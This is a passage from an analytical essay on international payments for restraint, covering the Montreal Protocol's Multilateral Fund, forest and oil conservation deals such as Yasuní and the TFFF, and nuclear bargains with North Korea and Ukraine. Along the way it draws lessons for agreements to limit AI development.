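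The calculation also depended on the price of CFCs, which the treaty itself was changing. As other countries closed their plants, CFCs became scarcer and the remaining makers could charge more. An owner would want compensation at the higher price, while a donor could reply that the treaty had caused the shortage. In the end the two sides bargained over one sum for each country.

Each yearly payment depended on an inspection of the previous year's production. Auditors working for the World Bank visited the plants and compared reported output with sales, stocks and purchases of raw materials. Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so a plant that used 1,120 tonnes and reported only 500 tonnes of CFC-11 would have had to explain what happened to the rest. When a plant closed for good, the owner had to dismantle the equipment so that nobody could restart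 it.

China stopped producing CFCs in July 2007, apart from small amounts for medical inhalers, and India stopped in August 2008, both ahead of schedule. Paying in instalments helped, because a government that cheated in the third year stood to lose seven more payments, but it did not deter cheating after the final payment.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The 1987 treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Its members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. They also had to refuse non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member that could show it was obeying the limits was exempt.

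Countries that stayed out of the treaty lost their supply of CFCs if they had no CFC industry, and lost customers if they exported refrigerators. The pressure to join grew as more countries did, because each new member was one fewer market for those outside. The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade restrictions central to the treaty's success. They also reduced leakage, since a company that moved its CFC factory to a non-member could no longer sell its output back to members.

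The effects of the trade rules and the Fund are hard to separate, because a country that joined the Protocol escaped the trade rules and became eligible for the Fund at the same time. China and India had large home markets and could have managed without exports for a while, so the money probably mattered more to them than to a small trading nation.

Governments have been slow to use trade restrictions against the protocol's own members. In November 2025 they suspended trade with North Korea in HCFCs, an early group of CFC substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that this was the first such suspension.

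Trade restrictions will also back up the treaty's newest part, the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It limits HFCs, the next group of substitutes, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. From 2033, the amendment's members may not trade HFCs with countries that haven't joined it. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reported. Shipping negotiators have no comparable trade restrictions, and the American government could threaten supporters of the shipping charge with tariffs without risking its own access to anything.

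### What $4.38 billion bought

By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and 87% of the projects were complete. The average project cost about $423,000. Approvals averaged $125 million a year over 35 years, about 3.5% of what a 1% levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise.

Over the same period the world phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances covered by the treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office. The Fund was not responsible for all of that. Richer countries gave up the chemicals at their own expense, and their companies developed the substitutes. Some factories in poorer countries would have switched without aid once CFCs became hard to buy. Almost every developing country took the money, so there is no comparison group. Still, China and India had refused to join without a fund, which is better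 evidence of additionality than exists for most payments for restraint.

The Fund's work on HFCs is at a much earlier stage. It invested $295.6 million in this work in the ten years after the Kigali Amendment, according to the Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling*. Much of this money pays for plans, regulations and the training of repair technicians. It is harder to prove that training technicians has prevented emissions than to prove that a factory has closed.

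### A smaller budget for 2027–2029

TEAP works out what developing countries need before each replenishment. In May 2026 it put the figure for 2027–2029 at $1.28–1.76 billion, and it later revised this to $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November governments agreed on $695 million after talks that ran into the early hours of a Saturday. The Ozone Secretariat's record confirms the sum and shows that nearly half of it is old money:

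| Term | New contributions | Carried over, with any interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $525.6 million | $439.4 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

The total covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need. New contributions fell by almost a third, to their lowest level since the first three-year budget, even before adjusting for inflation. In the previous round, donors agreed to $965 million, much closer to the need of at least $1 billion that IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) had cited.

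Many delegates felt that the new sum didn't match countries' growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Donors had argued all year that the estimate was inflated. At the July talks, the United States accused the panel of costing "maximalist" scenarios, and both it and Australia noted that the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients needed.

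They had a case, because TEAP measured the required cuts from each country's official baseline instead of its current use. A country with a baseline of 100 that has to reach 90, but already uses only 80, needs no cut, yet this method budgets for a cut of 10. TEAP replied that governments had told it to calculate the cuts this way. China's and India's HFC production is already well below their next limits, and TEAP budgeted only for preparing plans there.

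However, cooling gas use is growing quickly in hot countries, and a country that uses 80 today may well use 95 in a few years. TEAP also left out some management costs and assumed that foreign ownership would rule out 15% of manufacturing costs. Changing both would raise the estimate by about 15%. TEAP also made an assumption that pushes the estimate up, which is that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029. It admitted that this was optimistic.

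Timing also accounts for part of the gap. Under one of TEAP's two schedules, the work on HFCs costs at least $970 million in 2027–2029. The other schedule moves over $250 million of that to later years and raises the cost for 2030–2032 by about $175 million. Governments that pay less now may have postponed some of the cost.

Assessed contributions are steadier than gifts to the Adaptation Fund, but the total still depends on what donors will accept every three years. A levy with a fixed rate would have avoided the fight over the estimate. It would also have collected the same amount whether or not the recipients could spend it, and the Multilateral Fund already had $335 million left over.

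### CFC-11 from factories that should not exist

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 was entering the air about 25% faster than before 2012. The increase was roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, yet no country reported making the chemical. Old refrigerators and foam release some CFC-11 as they decay, but that amount should have been falling.

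EIA investigators posing as buyers found Chinese foam makers openly using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitute. A year later, Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 of the extra tonnes to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The Fund had already paid China twice to end this trade. Besides the $150 million for producers, it had approved about $54 million to help foam makers stop using CFC-11. Nobody has shown that the plants it paid to close started up again. More likely, other people set up small, hidden ones. The Fund had paid to close known factories, but people still knew how to make CFC-11 and there was still demand for it.

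China responded with inspections, arrests and new monitoring, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their level before the increase. Compliance recovered, but only after at least five years of illegal production. Detection depended on luck, because the monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan happen to be downwind of eastern China. Much of the world has no station nearby, so scientists couldn't say where the rest of the increase came from.

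Closing that gap has been slow. By 2025 experts had selected ten possible sites for new monitoring stations, and in 2026 the Fund's committee agreed to run pilot projects. But in November governments could not agree on the terms for host countries. EcoPortal reports that possible hosts worried about legal liability and control over their data. A state also has little reason to host a station that could detect violations by its own factories.

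### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

The other failure occurred outside the Fund, in the same Kyoto carbon market that supplied money to the Adaptation Fund. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, produce HFC-23 as a waste gas. The market's rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne of it earned 11,700 credits.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 and, as waste, 300 tonnes of HFC-23. Burning the HFC-23 earns 3.5 million credits, worth $35 million at $10 each. Selling the refrigerant at $1.50 a kilogram brings in $15 million, less than half as much.

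The lawyer Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that such projects would earn up to €4.7 billion in credits for work that cost about €100 million. The carbon market paid the going price for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, regardless of what avoiding it cost. Under the Fund's incremental-cost rule, donors would have paid roughly the €100 million.

The market's designers had foreseen part of the danger, so they allowed credits only for factories already running in the early 2000s and limited how much waste per tonne of refrigerant could count. But a factory could still produce up to those limits when it would otherwise have made less. Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market researcher, found in 2011 that some plants had produced less HFC-23 while they couldn't earn credits for it and more once they could. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

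The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, and the Fund pays only the cost of doing so. It has approved such projects in Argentina and Mexico. But the gas is still escaping. Kieran Stanley and his colleagues found in 2020 that emissions had reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, even though the cuts reported by China and India implied a steep fall. The discrepancy remained in November 2026, and governments responded by asking for more research and encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily.

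### Chemicals compared with AI

Ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem for countries to cooperate on. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. By its figures, the United States would have gained even if it had cut CFCs alone. Governments disagree far more about how dangerous AI is, and few would restrict their own AI development alone.

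Incremental-cost grants could be so small because a refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold. Some restraint in AI is similar, such as when a developer delays a release to fix a safeguard. An auditor could estimate the extra cost, and the developer still has a product to sell afterwards. But a state that gives up a system because it is too powerful has no substitute for that power. An incremental-cost grant would have to cover everything the state hoped to gain, including any lead over a rival, and no consultant could audit that the way one audited a CFC plant's sales.

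A few companies produce nearly all advanced AI chips, so the supply is at least as concentrated as that of CFCs was, but anyone with a copy of a model can run it. Auditors could watch a CFC plant being cut up, and its owner would have had to rebuild it to resume production. A developer that deleted a dangerous model in front of inspectors might have a copy elsewhere, and its engineers would still know how to train another.

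Verification would be harder still. Scientists caught the CFC-11 makers because the gas drifts across borders and more of it was entering the air than old refrigerators and foam could explain. A secret training run releases no comparable gas. Inspectors could look for chips and electricity use, but both also serve innocent purposes.

The money would also have to flow in a different direction. The Fund's donors had promised to give up CFCs and were paying poorer countries to follow. In AI, many of the companies that would have to hold back are American, and the US government would normally be the largest donor. It would hardly provide 22% of a fund's budget to receive compensation from that fund, unless China and other states contributed enough to make up the difference.

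The protocol's trade rules are a better model for AI than its grants. Countries that want advanced AI need chips from a short supply chain, much as refrigerator makers once needed CFCs from members of the treaty. If the states that control the chip supply sold only to countries inside an agreement, countries outside it would lose access to those chips. But the supplier states would have to join first, and the United States already restricts chip exports for its own reasons.

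## Payments to leave oil and forest untouched

A factory that took money from the Multilateral Fund could keep making refrigerators with a different gas, but a country that leaves an oil field or a forest untouched has nothing comparable to sell instead. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave one of its largest oil fields undrilled if other countries made up half of the lost income, and hardly anyone paid. Governments have since promised much larger sums to keep forests standing, though it is often unclear how much forest the money saves.

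### Ecuador's offer at Yasuní

The field, called ITT after its three parts (Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini), lies under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. It held an estimated 846 million barrels, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2013) valued at $7.2 billion at 2007 prices. President Rafael Correa asked for at least $3.6 billion, according to a summary on the website of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Ecuador's envoy told Gulf Times that the country hoped to raise this over 13 years and that leaving the oil underground would avoid 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That works out to about $9 a tonne, a low price for climate policy.

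UNDP held the main trust fund from August 2010. Donors received certificates in which Ecuador promised to leave the oil in the ground indefinitely. The certificates paid no interest and never expired, according to MercoPress (2010). Donors who had given more than $50,000 could claim a refund if a later government drilled.

Ecuador's promise to refund donors if it drilled was a weak guarantee. If it had drilled 20 years after a $10 million donation, the donor would have got back only the original $10 million. At 5% interest, that refund was worth $3.8 million at the time of the gift. The refund wouldn't have deterred drilling either. Even if donors had paid the full $3.6 billion, a later government could have sold $7.2 billion of oil, refunded them all and kept half the money. A rise in the oil price would have made drilling more profitable without increasing the refund.

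By August 2013 Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target, according to Ecuador Times (2013). Its fundraising team had spent $7.3 million to raise that amount. The Ecologist's *Project to leave oil in ground under Yasuní park reaches $300m* gave much higher figures, with $64 million deposited and over $300 million pledged or given. The higher figures may include aid and debt relief that never passed through the trust funds.

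Correa cancelled the offer that month and blamed the lack of foreign support. Free riding was an obvious problem. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, had refused to contribute to the fund because he didn't want to set a precedent of paying countries for doing nothing. Correa had also kept open the option of drilling throughout the campaign, which put pressure on donors but gave them a reason to doubt his promise.

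The state oil company began drilling in 2016. In August 2023 Ecuadorians voted by 58.95% to stop, with no foreign payment on offer. A year later the government closed the first of the field's 247 wells, according to Morales's *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero* (2024). In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered an immediate halt to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two Indigenous peoples who live nearby in voluntary isolation. But Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that the government let production continue through 2025, and oil was still flowing in September 2026, according to the campaign group Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026).

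A government that ignores its own voters and an international court might well have broken a promise to donors too. But timing also mattered, because restraint in 2007 meant leaving an oil field undeveloped, and by 2023 it meant shutting down a working business that the state budget relied on.

### Norway's payments to Brazil and Guyana

Norway is the largest contributor to REDD+, a United Nations programme that pays developing countries to reduce deforestation. Norway paid Brazil $1.2 billion after clearing in the Amazon fell sharply between 2005 and 2012, according to *The Conservation Multiplier* by the Norwegian economist Bård Harstad (2022). In 2019 the two governments disagreed over how freely Brazil could spend the money, and Norway suspended its payments.

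Clearing had begun to fall before Norway's first payment, so it is hard to credit Norway with the decline. Clearing rose again under President Jair Bolsonaro, and his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, claimed in November 2026 that it had dropped by 71% since 2022. Brazil's choice of president seems to have affected clearing more than the foreign money did.

The contract with Guyana used a formula, which Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, describes:

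payment = $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide × 100 tonnes per hectare × (baseline clearing − actual clearing)

The baseline is a forecast of how much forest the country would clear without the payment. Each hectare below it earns $500.

Suppose a donor pays a country $500 for each hectare by which its forest clearing falls below an agreed baseline, and the country would clear 20,000 hectares next year without payment. If the baseline is accurate and the country clears that much, it earns nothing. If it negotiates a baseline of 60,000 hectares, it earns $20 million for 40,000 hectares that nobody was going to clear. If the money also persuades it to save 5,000 hectares, the payment rises to $22.5 million, so the donor has paid $4,500 for each hectare it saved instead of $500.

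Neither side has much reason to object to a high baseline, because the recipient gets more money and the donor can report a larger success. A baseline set at a country's past rate of clearing is harder to inflate, but it rewards countries that used to clear a lot and offers almost nothing to one like Guyana, which had kept nearly all of its forest. Norway therefore agreed to a baseline well above Guyana's past rate.

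### What evaluations found

Harstad quotes a 2019 assessment in which IPBES, the UN's scientific panel on biodiversity, called the literature on forest carbon projects "mixed". The studies differ mainly in what they compare the forest with.

In 2019, Anand Roopsind and his colleagues compared Guyana with a combination of similar countries to estimate the effect of Norway's payments. They found that the programme reduced tree cover loss by 35% between 2010 and 2015 and avoided 12.8 million tonnes of emissions. Norway had offered up to $250 million, which at $5 a tonne should have bought 50 million tonnes. If Norway paid all of it, the real price was nearly $20 a tonne. Tree cover loss increased again after the payments ended.

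Private carbon projects did worse. In *Science* in 2023, Thales West and his colleagues compared 26 project sites in six countries with similar forest elsewhere and found that most hadn't significantly reduced clearing. For 18 projects with enough information, only about 6% of the expected credits matched real reductions, mainly because the baselines overestimated how much forest would be cleared without the projects. Verra, which certifies many such projects, disputed the study's method.

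The best evidence that payments can work comes from a randomised trial in Uganda, which Seema Jayachandran and her colleagues published in 2017. They offered landowners in some villages about $28 a year for each hectare they left uncut. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. Because the researchers could compare the two groups, nobody had to negotiate a forecast of how much tree cover would have been lost without the payments.

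### The Tropical Forest Forever Facility

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched in November 2025, would pay countries $4 a year for every hectare of standing forest, without using a baseline. More than 70 developing countries are eligible, with about 1.1 billion hectares between them, so paying for all of it would cost roughly $4.4 billion a year.

The payments to forest countries would come from investment returns. Governments and charities would sponsor the fund with $25 billion, private investors would add $100 billion, and the fund would buy a portfolio of bonds and similar assets. Woodwell Climate's *Bringing finance to forests* explains that the fund would pay its investors and sponsors first, and forest countries would get what was left. The sponsors' money would absorb losses before the private investors lost anything.

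Suppose the $125 billion earns 8%, or $10 billion, and the fund owes investors and sponsors $6 billion. That leaves $4 billion for forest countries. If the return falls by a fifth, to 6.4%, the fund earns $8 billion and has $2 billion left, so forest countries receive half as much.

Under the draft rules, a country that clears more than 0.5% of its forest a year gets nothing, according to Carbon Brief. Below that, the fund deducts $400 for each cleared hectare, or $800 if the country clears more than 0.3%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. For each hectare damaged by fire, the fund deducts the payment for 35 hectares, or $140. The table shows the deductions for clearing in a country with 10 million hectares of forest.

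| Share of forest cleared in the year | Payment before deductions | Deduction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | $40 million | $4 million | $36 million |
| 0.29% | $40 million | $11.6 million | $28.4 million |
| 0.31% | $40 million | $24.8 million | $15.2 million |
| 0.50% | $40 million | $40 million | $0 |

A country near the 0.3% line has a strong reason to stay under it, since clearing the 2,000 hectares between the second and third rows would cost it $13.2 million. Elsewhere the incentive is weaker. When the deforestation rate is low, clearing one more hectare costs the government $400, while Harstad cites estimates that losing a hectare of Brazilian Amazon costs the world at least $9,000.

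The fund avoids inflated baselines by not requiring additionality, or proof that payments prevent clearing, for most of its spending. A country whose forest is too remote for anyone to clear still gets $4 a hectare. This may be an acceptable trade-off, because the rule is simple and can be checked by satellite. The rule also rewards countries that never cleared much, which Norway had to do through a generous baseline. But countries outside the fund, or above its ceiling, can still clear more. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, warned at the launch that the fund must address this leakage, as well as logging and roads that degrade forests without removing them, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP30 launches global forest finance facility amid indigenous rights concerns* (2025).

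By 11 November 2026 the fund had pledges of $7.8 billion against an interim target of $10 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World’s Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026). Jornal do Comércio's *COP31* (2026) lists Norway as the largest backer with $3 billion, followed by Germany with €1 billion and Brazil and Indonesia with $1 billion each.

The real total is probably lower. Norway's contribution is a loan that the fund must repay by 2075. Carvalho and Sousa's *Norway pledges $3B for forest fund, with conditions* reports that when Norway announced the loan, it required at least $9.8 billion from other donors by 2026 and capped its own share at 20%. A year after the announcement, other donors had pledged only about $4.8 billion. At a strict 20% share, Norway would lend $1.2 billion and the total would be $6 billion. UA.News' *Indonesia and Brazil pledge $1bn each to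 TFFF* relays a later report that Norway would finance up to 20% of the first $10 billion, or up to $2 billion.

The fund still had to register its investment arm in Luxembourg and open a bank account, according to Exame's *Filantropia promete US$ 88 milhões ao fundo brasileiro de florestas na COP31* (2026). It plans to make its first payments in 2027. If it invested $7.8 billion at the margin used in the example, without any private money, it would have about $250 million a year for forests. That would pay the full rate on 62 million hectares, about 6% of the eligible forest.

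### Buying the oil outright

Even an honest country that is paid to leave its oil in the ground can't stop other countries from pumping more. The ITT field held enough oil to meet world demand for about nine days, and other producers could easily have replaced it.

Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, argues that a group of countries could buy the right deposits to stop other producers from replacing the fuel it leaves in the ground. Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel and the group closes some of its own wells. The price rises to $70, and producers elsewhere open fields where a barrel costs between $60 and $70 to extract, replacing part of the lost supply. If the group had bought those fields first, it could have kept them closed. The fields would have been cheap, since they earned nothing at $60 and would earn at most $10 a barrel at $70.

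In Harstad's model, once countries have made every such deal that benefits both sides, leakage stops and the world burns the right amount of fuel. This holds even if many countries never join a climate agreement. Harstad told Mongabay (2012) that his results had strengthened his belief in projects like Yasuní.

But Ecuador offered a promise about one field and kept ownership of it, whereas the model requires the group to buy all the fields that a higher price would bring into use. Harstad also notes that real sales could fail because countries might search for new deposits just to sell them, or a government could take back a field after selling it. Buyers might also delay payment, which he analysed separately.

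### Why the buyer waits and the owner threatens

A car buyer goes without the car until they buy it, but someone who would pay to protect a forest already has what they want while the forest stands, so they can put off paying. Harstad's 2013 paper shows how this can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

Suppose clearing a forest is worth 6 to its owner, a foreign buyer values keeping it at 10, and the price would be 8. Money a year from now is worth 90% as much as money today. An owner who is sure of a sale next year will wait, because 8 next year is worth 7.2 now, which is more than the 6 from clearing. But if the owner is going to wait, the buyer has no reason to pay. If the buyer never pays, the owner clears the forest, and the buyer loses 10 when it could have paid 8 at the start.

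So neither side can behave predictably. In the model's stable outcome, both act at random, with these chances each year:

chance that the buyer pays = C ÷ (P − C) × (1 − δ) ÷ δ

chance that an unpaid owner clears = (1 − δ) × P ÷ (E − δ × P)

C is the value of clearing, P the price, E the buyer's loss and δ the value of next year's money. With the numbers above, the buyer has a 33% chance of paying, and an unpaid owner has a 29% chance of clearing. The forest eventually survives in 64% of cases and disappears in 36%, although an immediate sale would have left both sides better off. For a large forest, the same percentages can describe the shares that the buyer protects and the owner clears.

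In the model, the owner also has a perverse incentive to make clearing the forest more valuable. If a new road raises the value of clearing from 6 to 7, the chance that the buyer pays rises from 33% to 78%. An owner who makes the forest more valuable to the buyer, perhaps by protecting rare animals, gains nothing. The plants that earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 faced a similar incentive.

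Having more buyers makes the problem worse. Each hopes that another will pay, so the owner has to clear the forest faster to get any of them to act. Something similar happened at Yasuní, although Correa waited six years before he carried out his threat.

These results depend on the buyer being free to stay away from negotiations. Harstad notes that the two sides would otherwise agree immediately. This is a good argument for a levy, because a fund that already holds the money and has a duty to spend it has less reason to wait. The fund would still need protection against owners who exaggerate their plans.

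Paying owners year by year to leave a forest standing has the same problem, and the forest is at risk again whenever a contract ends. Harstad still expects countries to rent foreign forests rather than buy them, because the owner can usually guard them more cheaply than a distant buyer could.

In a 2022 paper, Harstad describes a political disadvantage of paying governments to conserve forests. A farm lobby has to pay a government only once to open a forest, since cleared land rarely becomes forest again, while a donor has to outbid the lobby every year. A government that expects to lose the next election will also care little about payments that would go to its rivals. Harstad suggests that donors may do better in some cases by paying for services that benefit the whole public, or even by paying the lobby to stop lobbying.

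### Restraint when the option never expires

A developer that agrees not to build an AI system can still build it next year, much as a country that leaves oil underground can still pump it later. Paying for each year of restraint therefore suits AI better than a single payment with a refund guarantee. A refund would do little for countries that the system had already harmed.

Buying an asset to leave it unused works less well for AI than for oil. An oil field has one location and one owner, but a second developer can build a similar AI system without buying anything from the first. The nearest equivalent to an oil deposit is a stock of advanced chips. A group of countries could buy chips and leave them idle, but this would raise the price, and manufacturers would respond by making more. Newly discovered deposits create the same problem for oil, but a less severe one.

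The payment needed to secure restraint would also tend to rise as better algorithms made AI systems cheaper to build. Suppose the state in the earlier example expected to get 10 from its AI system after spending 4 to build it, for a gain of 6. If the cost fell tenfold in two years, in line with the estimates for compute that Ho and colleagues cited, the state would spend 0.4 and gain 9.6. If the harm to other states were still 10, the gap between the most they would pay and the least the state would accept would shrink from 4 to 0.4. Under a long contract at a fixed price, the state would have more reason to break the agreement each year.

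Baselines for AI developers would be even less reliable than those for forests. West and his colleagues could compare a protected forest with similar land nearby, but there are only a few frontier developers, and each one's plans depend on what the others do. A fund could copy the forest facility and pay for a condition that inspectors can check, such as the absence of training runs above a set size. But it would then pay many states that never intended to carry out such runs, and it could not check compliance by satellite as the forest facility can.

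An endowment like the forest facility's would suit AI in one respect, because the sponsors' capital stays in the fund and a country that breaks the rules loses future payments. With the margin used in the earlier example, paying out $1 billion a year would require about $31 billion of capital. But losing the payments would matter little to a state that expected to earn far more from a new AI system.

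## Payments to give up nuclear weapons and reactors

Governments have paid for nuclear restraint several times since 1990, even though the technology had great military value and the two sides often distrusted each other. North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years in exchange for oil and the promise of two power reactors, but later built nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads for reactor fuel, money and assurances about its borders. Russia sold 500 tonnes of weapons uranium to American power companies.

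### Oil and reactors for a North Korean freeze

In 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had questioned how much plutonium the country had made. The dispute nearly led to war before the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

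North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors, whose used fuel is a convenient source of plutonium for bombs. The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors by 2003 and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Aoki (2017) explains in *KEDO* that material from light-water reactors is harder to divert to weapons, and that North Korea would have had to buy the reactors' fuel abroad.

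The oil compensated North Korea mostly for electricity it had never produced. Only one of its three reactors worked, and at 5 megawatts it could generate at most 44,000 megawatt-hours a year. An ordinary power station could generate about 1.8 million megawatt-hours from the oil, roughly what all three reactors might have produced if North Korea had finished the other two. This resembles Guyana's generous forest baseline, but the Americans were paying to prevent bombs. *The Unfinished Project* (Chang, 2006) cites experts who thought ten more years of operation could have yielded enough material for several tens of bombs.

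The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build the reactors and supply the oil. The White House's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) sets out how each side's steps depended on the other's:

| KEDO's step | North Korea's step |
|---|---|
| Sign the supply agreement | Let inspectors return to sites outside the freeze |
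| Build a "significant portion" of the project | Satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium |
| Begin delivering key nuclear parts | Send its used fuel abroad |
| Finish the first reactor | Begin dismantling the old reactors |
| Finish the second reactor | Finish dismantling them |

North Korea had to pass the inspection before it received the nuclear parts, without which the buildings were useless. But it kept its used fuel, and the plutonium in it, for years after the oil began to arrive.

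### Who paid for the oil and the reactors

KEDO expected the reactors to cost $4.6 billion. South Korea offered 70% and Japan about $1 billion, which left about $400 million that nobody had agreed to pay. North Korea was supposed to repay the full cost without interest over 20 years, including a three-year grace period. Discounted at 5% a year, full repayment would have been worth about $2.7 billion when the reactors opened, so the loan included a gift of almost $2 billion. Aoki reports that some KEDO members doubted they would be repaid at all.

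The United States took the lead in paying for the oil, with money that Congress had to approve. In 1995 the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told Congress to expect an annual cost of $20–30 million. The oil delivered in 2001 cost $90.9 million, according to KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002). Including earlier debts, KEDO owed $106.9 million for oil that year but had only $72.6 million in contributions to pay it.

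Shipments were often late as a result. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, attributes irregular deliveries in the first three years to a shortage of funds. The European Union contributed €15 million a year, later €20 million, in return for a seat on KEDO's board, but the funding gap remained. A levy with earmarked revenue could have prevented some of these delays, which gave North Korea a valid complaint. The levy would also have needed a cash reserve, because KEDO had promised a fixed tonnage of oil and prices kept changing.

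North Korea had agreed to use the oil only for heat and electricity. KEDO installed meters at seven power stations and used control-room records at an eighth. The meters often broke down in 2001, and KEDO provisionally accepted North Korea's own figures when they looked plausible. Errors had limited consequences because heavy fuel oil is a poor fuel for trucks and tanks.

North Korea also tried to renegotiate once work had begun. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site in a dispute over pay. The contractor brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan. Aoki says this cost more than the pay rise would have, but some KEDO members wanted to show that they wouldn't give in.

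### The disputed collapse

KEDO poured the first reactor's foundations in August 2002, although both reactors were due in 2003. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. Chang writes that North Korea admitted it, but North Korea later denied having made any such admission.

KEDO stopped the oil shipments in December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor. KEDO suspended construction a year later and cancelled the project in May 2006, with the reactors about 35% complete and $1.5 billion spent. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb that October.

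KEDO officially blames North Korea for not taking the steps it had promised, and so does Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), an insider's account, argues that the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff" because it disliked a deal made under President Clinton. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2005), demanded American compensation for the lost reactors.

The evidence supports part of each account. The Agreed Framework committed North Korea to carrying out an earlier joint declaration with South Korea that renounced uranium enrichment, so a secret enrichment programme was a serious breach. But the Americans and their partners were years late with the reactors, and the Bush administration had been sceptical of the deal before it made the accusation. Its response also ended a freeze that inspectors could verify. North Korea still had about 8,000 used fuel rods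 and said in 2003 that it had extracted their plutonium, enough for perhaps five or six bombs.

The project might have failed anyway. North Korea's electricity grid couldn't handle even one of the new reactors, and no KEDO member wanted to pay the more than $1 billion needed to upgrade it. The suppliers also had no protection against claims from an accident. Even according to 38 North's account, nobody can know whether finishing the reactors would have stopped the weapons programme.

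The freeze delayed plutonium production for eight years and had cost the United States $403.7 million by 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). South Korea's costs have continued much longer because it borrowed to pay its share. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* puts the interest alone at 2 trillion won.

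An agreement on AI could fail in the same way if a state accepted payment to close its largest data centre while its researchers looked for a method that needed fewer chips. Inspectors would see that the data centre was idle, as they saw that the reactor was frozen, but they would miss the research.

### Reactor fuel for Ukraine's warheads

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, including about 1,900 strategic warheads. According to Brookings' *The Trilateral Process*, the United States stepped in because Ukraine's talks with Russia about removing the warheads appeared to break down in September 1993. In January 1994 the three countries' presidents agreed that Ukraine would send every warhead to Russia for dismantling.

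Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads with fuel of equal value for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. According to Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*, officials valued Ukraine's share at about $1 billion, which works out to roughly $530,000 a warhead. The United States also promised at least $175 million towards dismantling Ukraine's nuclear forces, through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress funded to secure former Soviet weapons.

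The annex to the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) gives the terms of the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian representatives would watch the warheads being dismantled in Russia. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help cover transport, dismantling and fuel production, and would deduct this sum from later payments for Russian uranium.

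If Russia had failed to deliver, Ukraine would have lost about a tenth of its strategic warheads and kept the rest. Both sides continued the exchange, and the last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996. Ukraine had been less careful with its smaller tactical weapons, which had all gone to Russia by May 1992. A summit record at the National Security Archive shows that in 1994 the presidents were still leaving payment for those weapons to future negotiation, and by then Ukraine could no longer threaten to keep them.

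### Two readings of Ukraine's bargain

The United States, Britain and Russia also gave Ukraine security assurances, signed in Budapest in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if an aggressor used nuclear weapons, although Russia can veto council action. They did not promise to defend Ukraine, though Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum* introduces the assurances as a guarantee of its territory.

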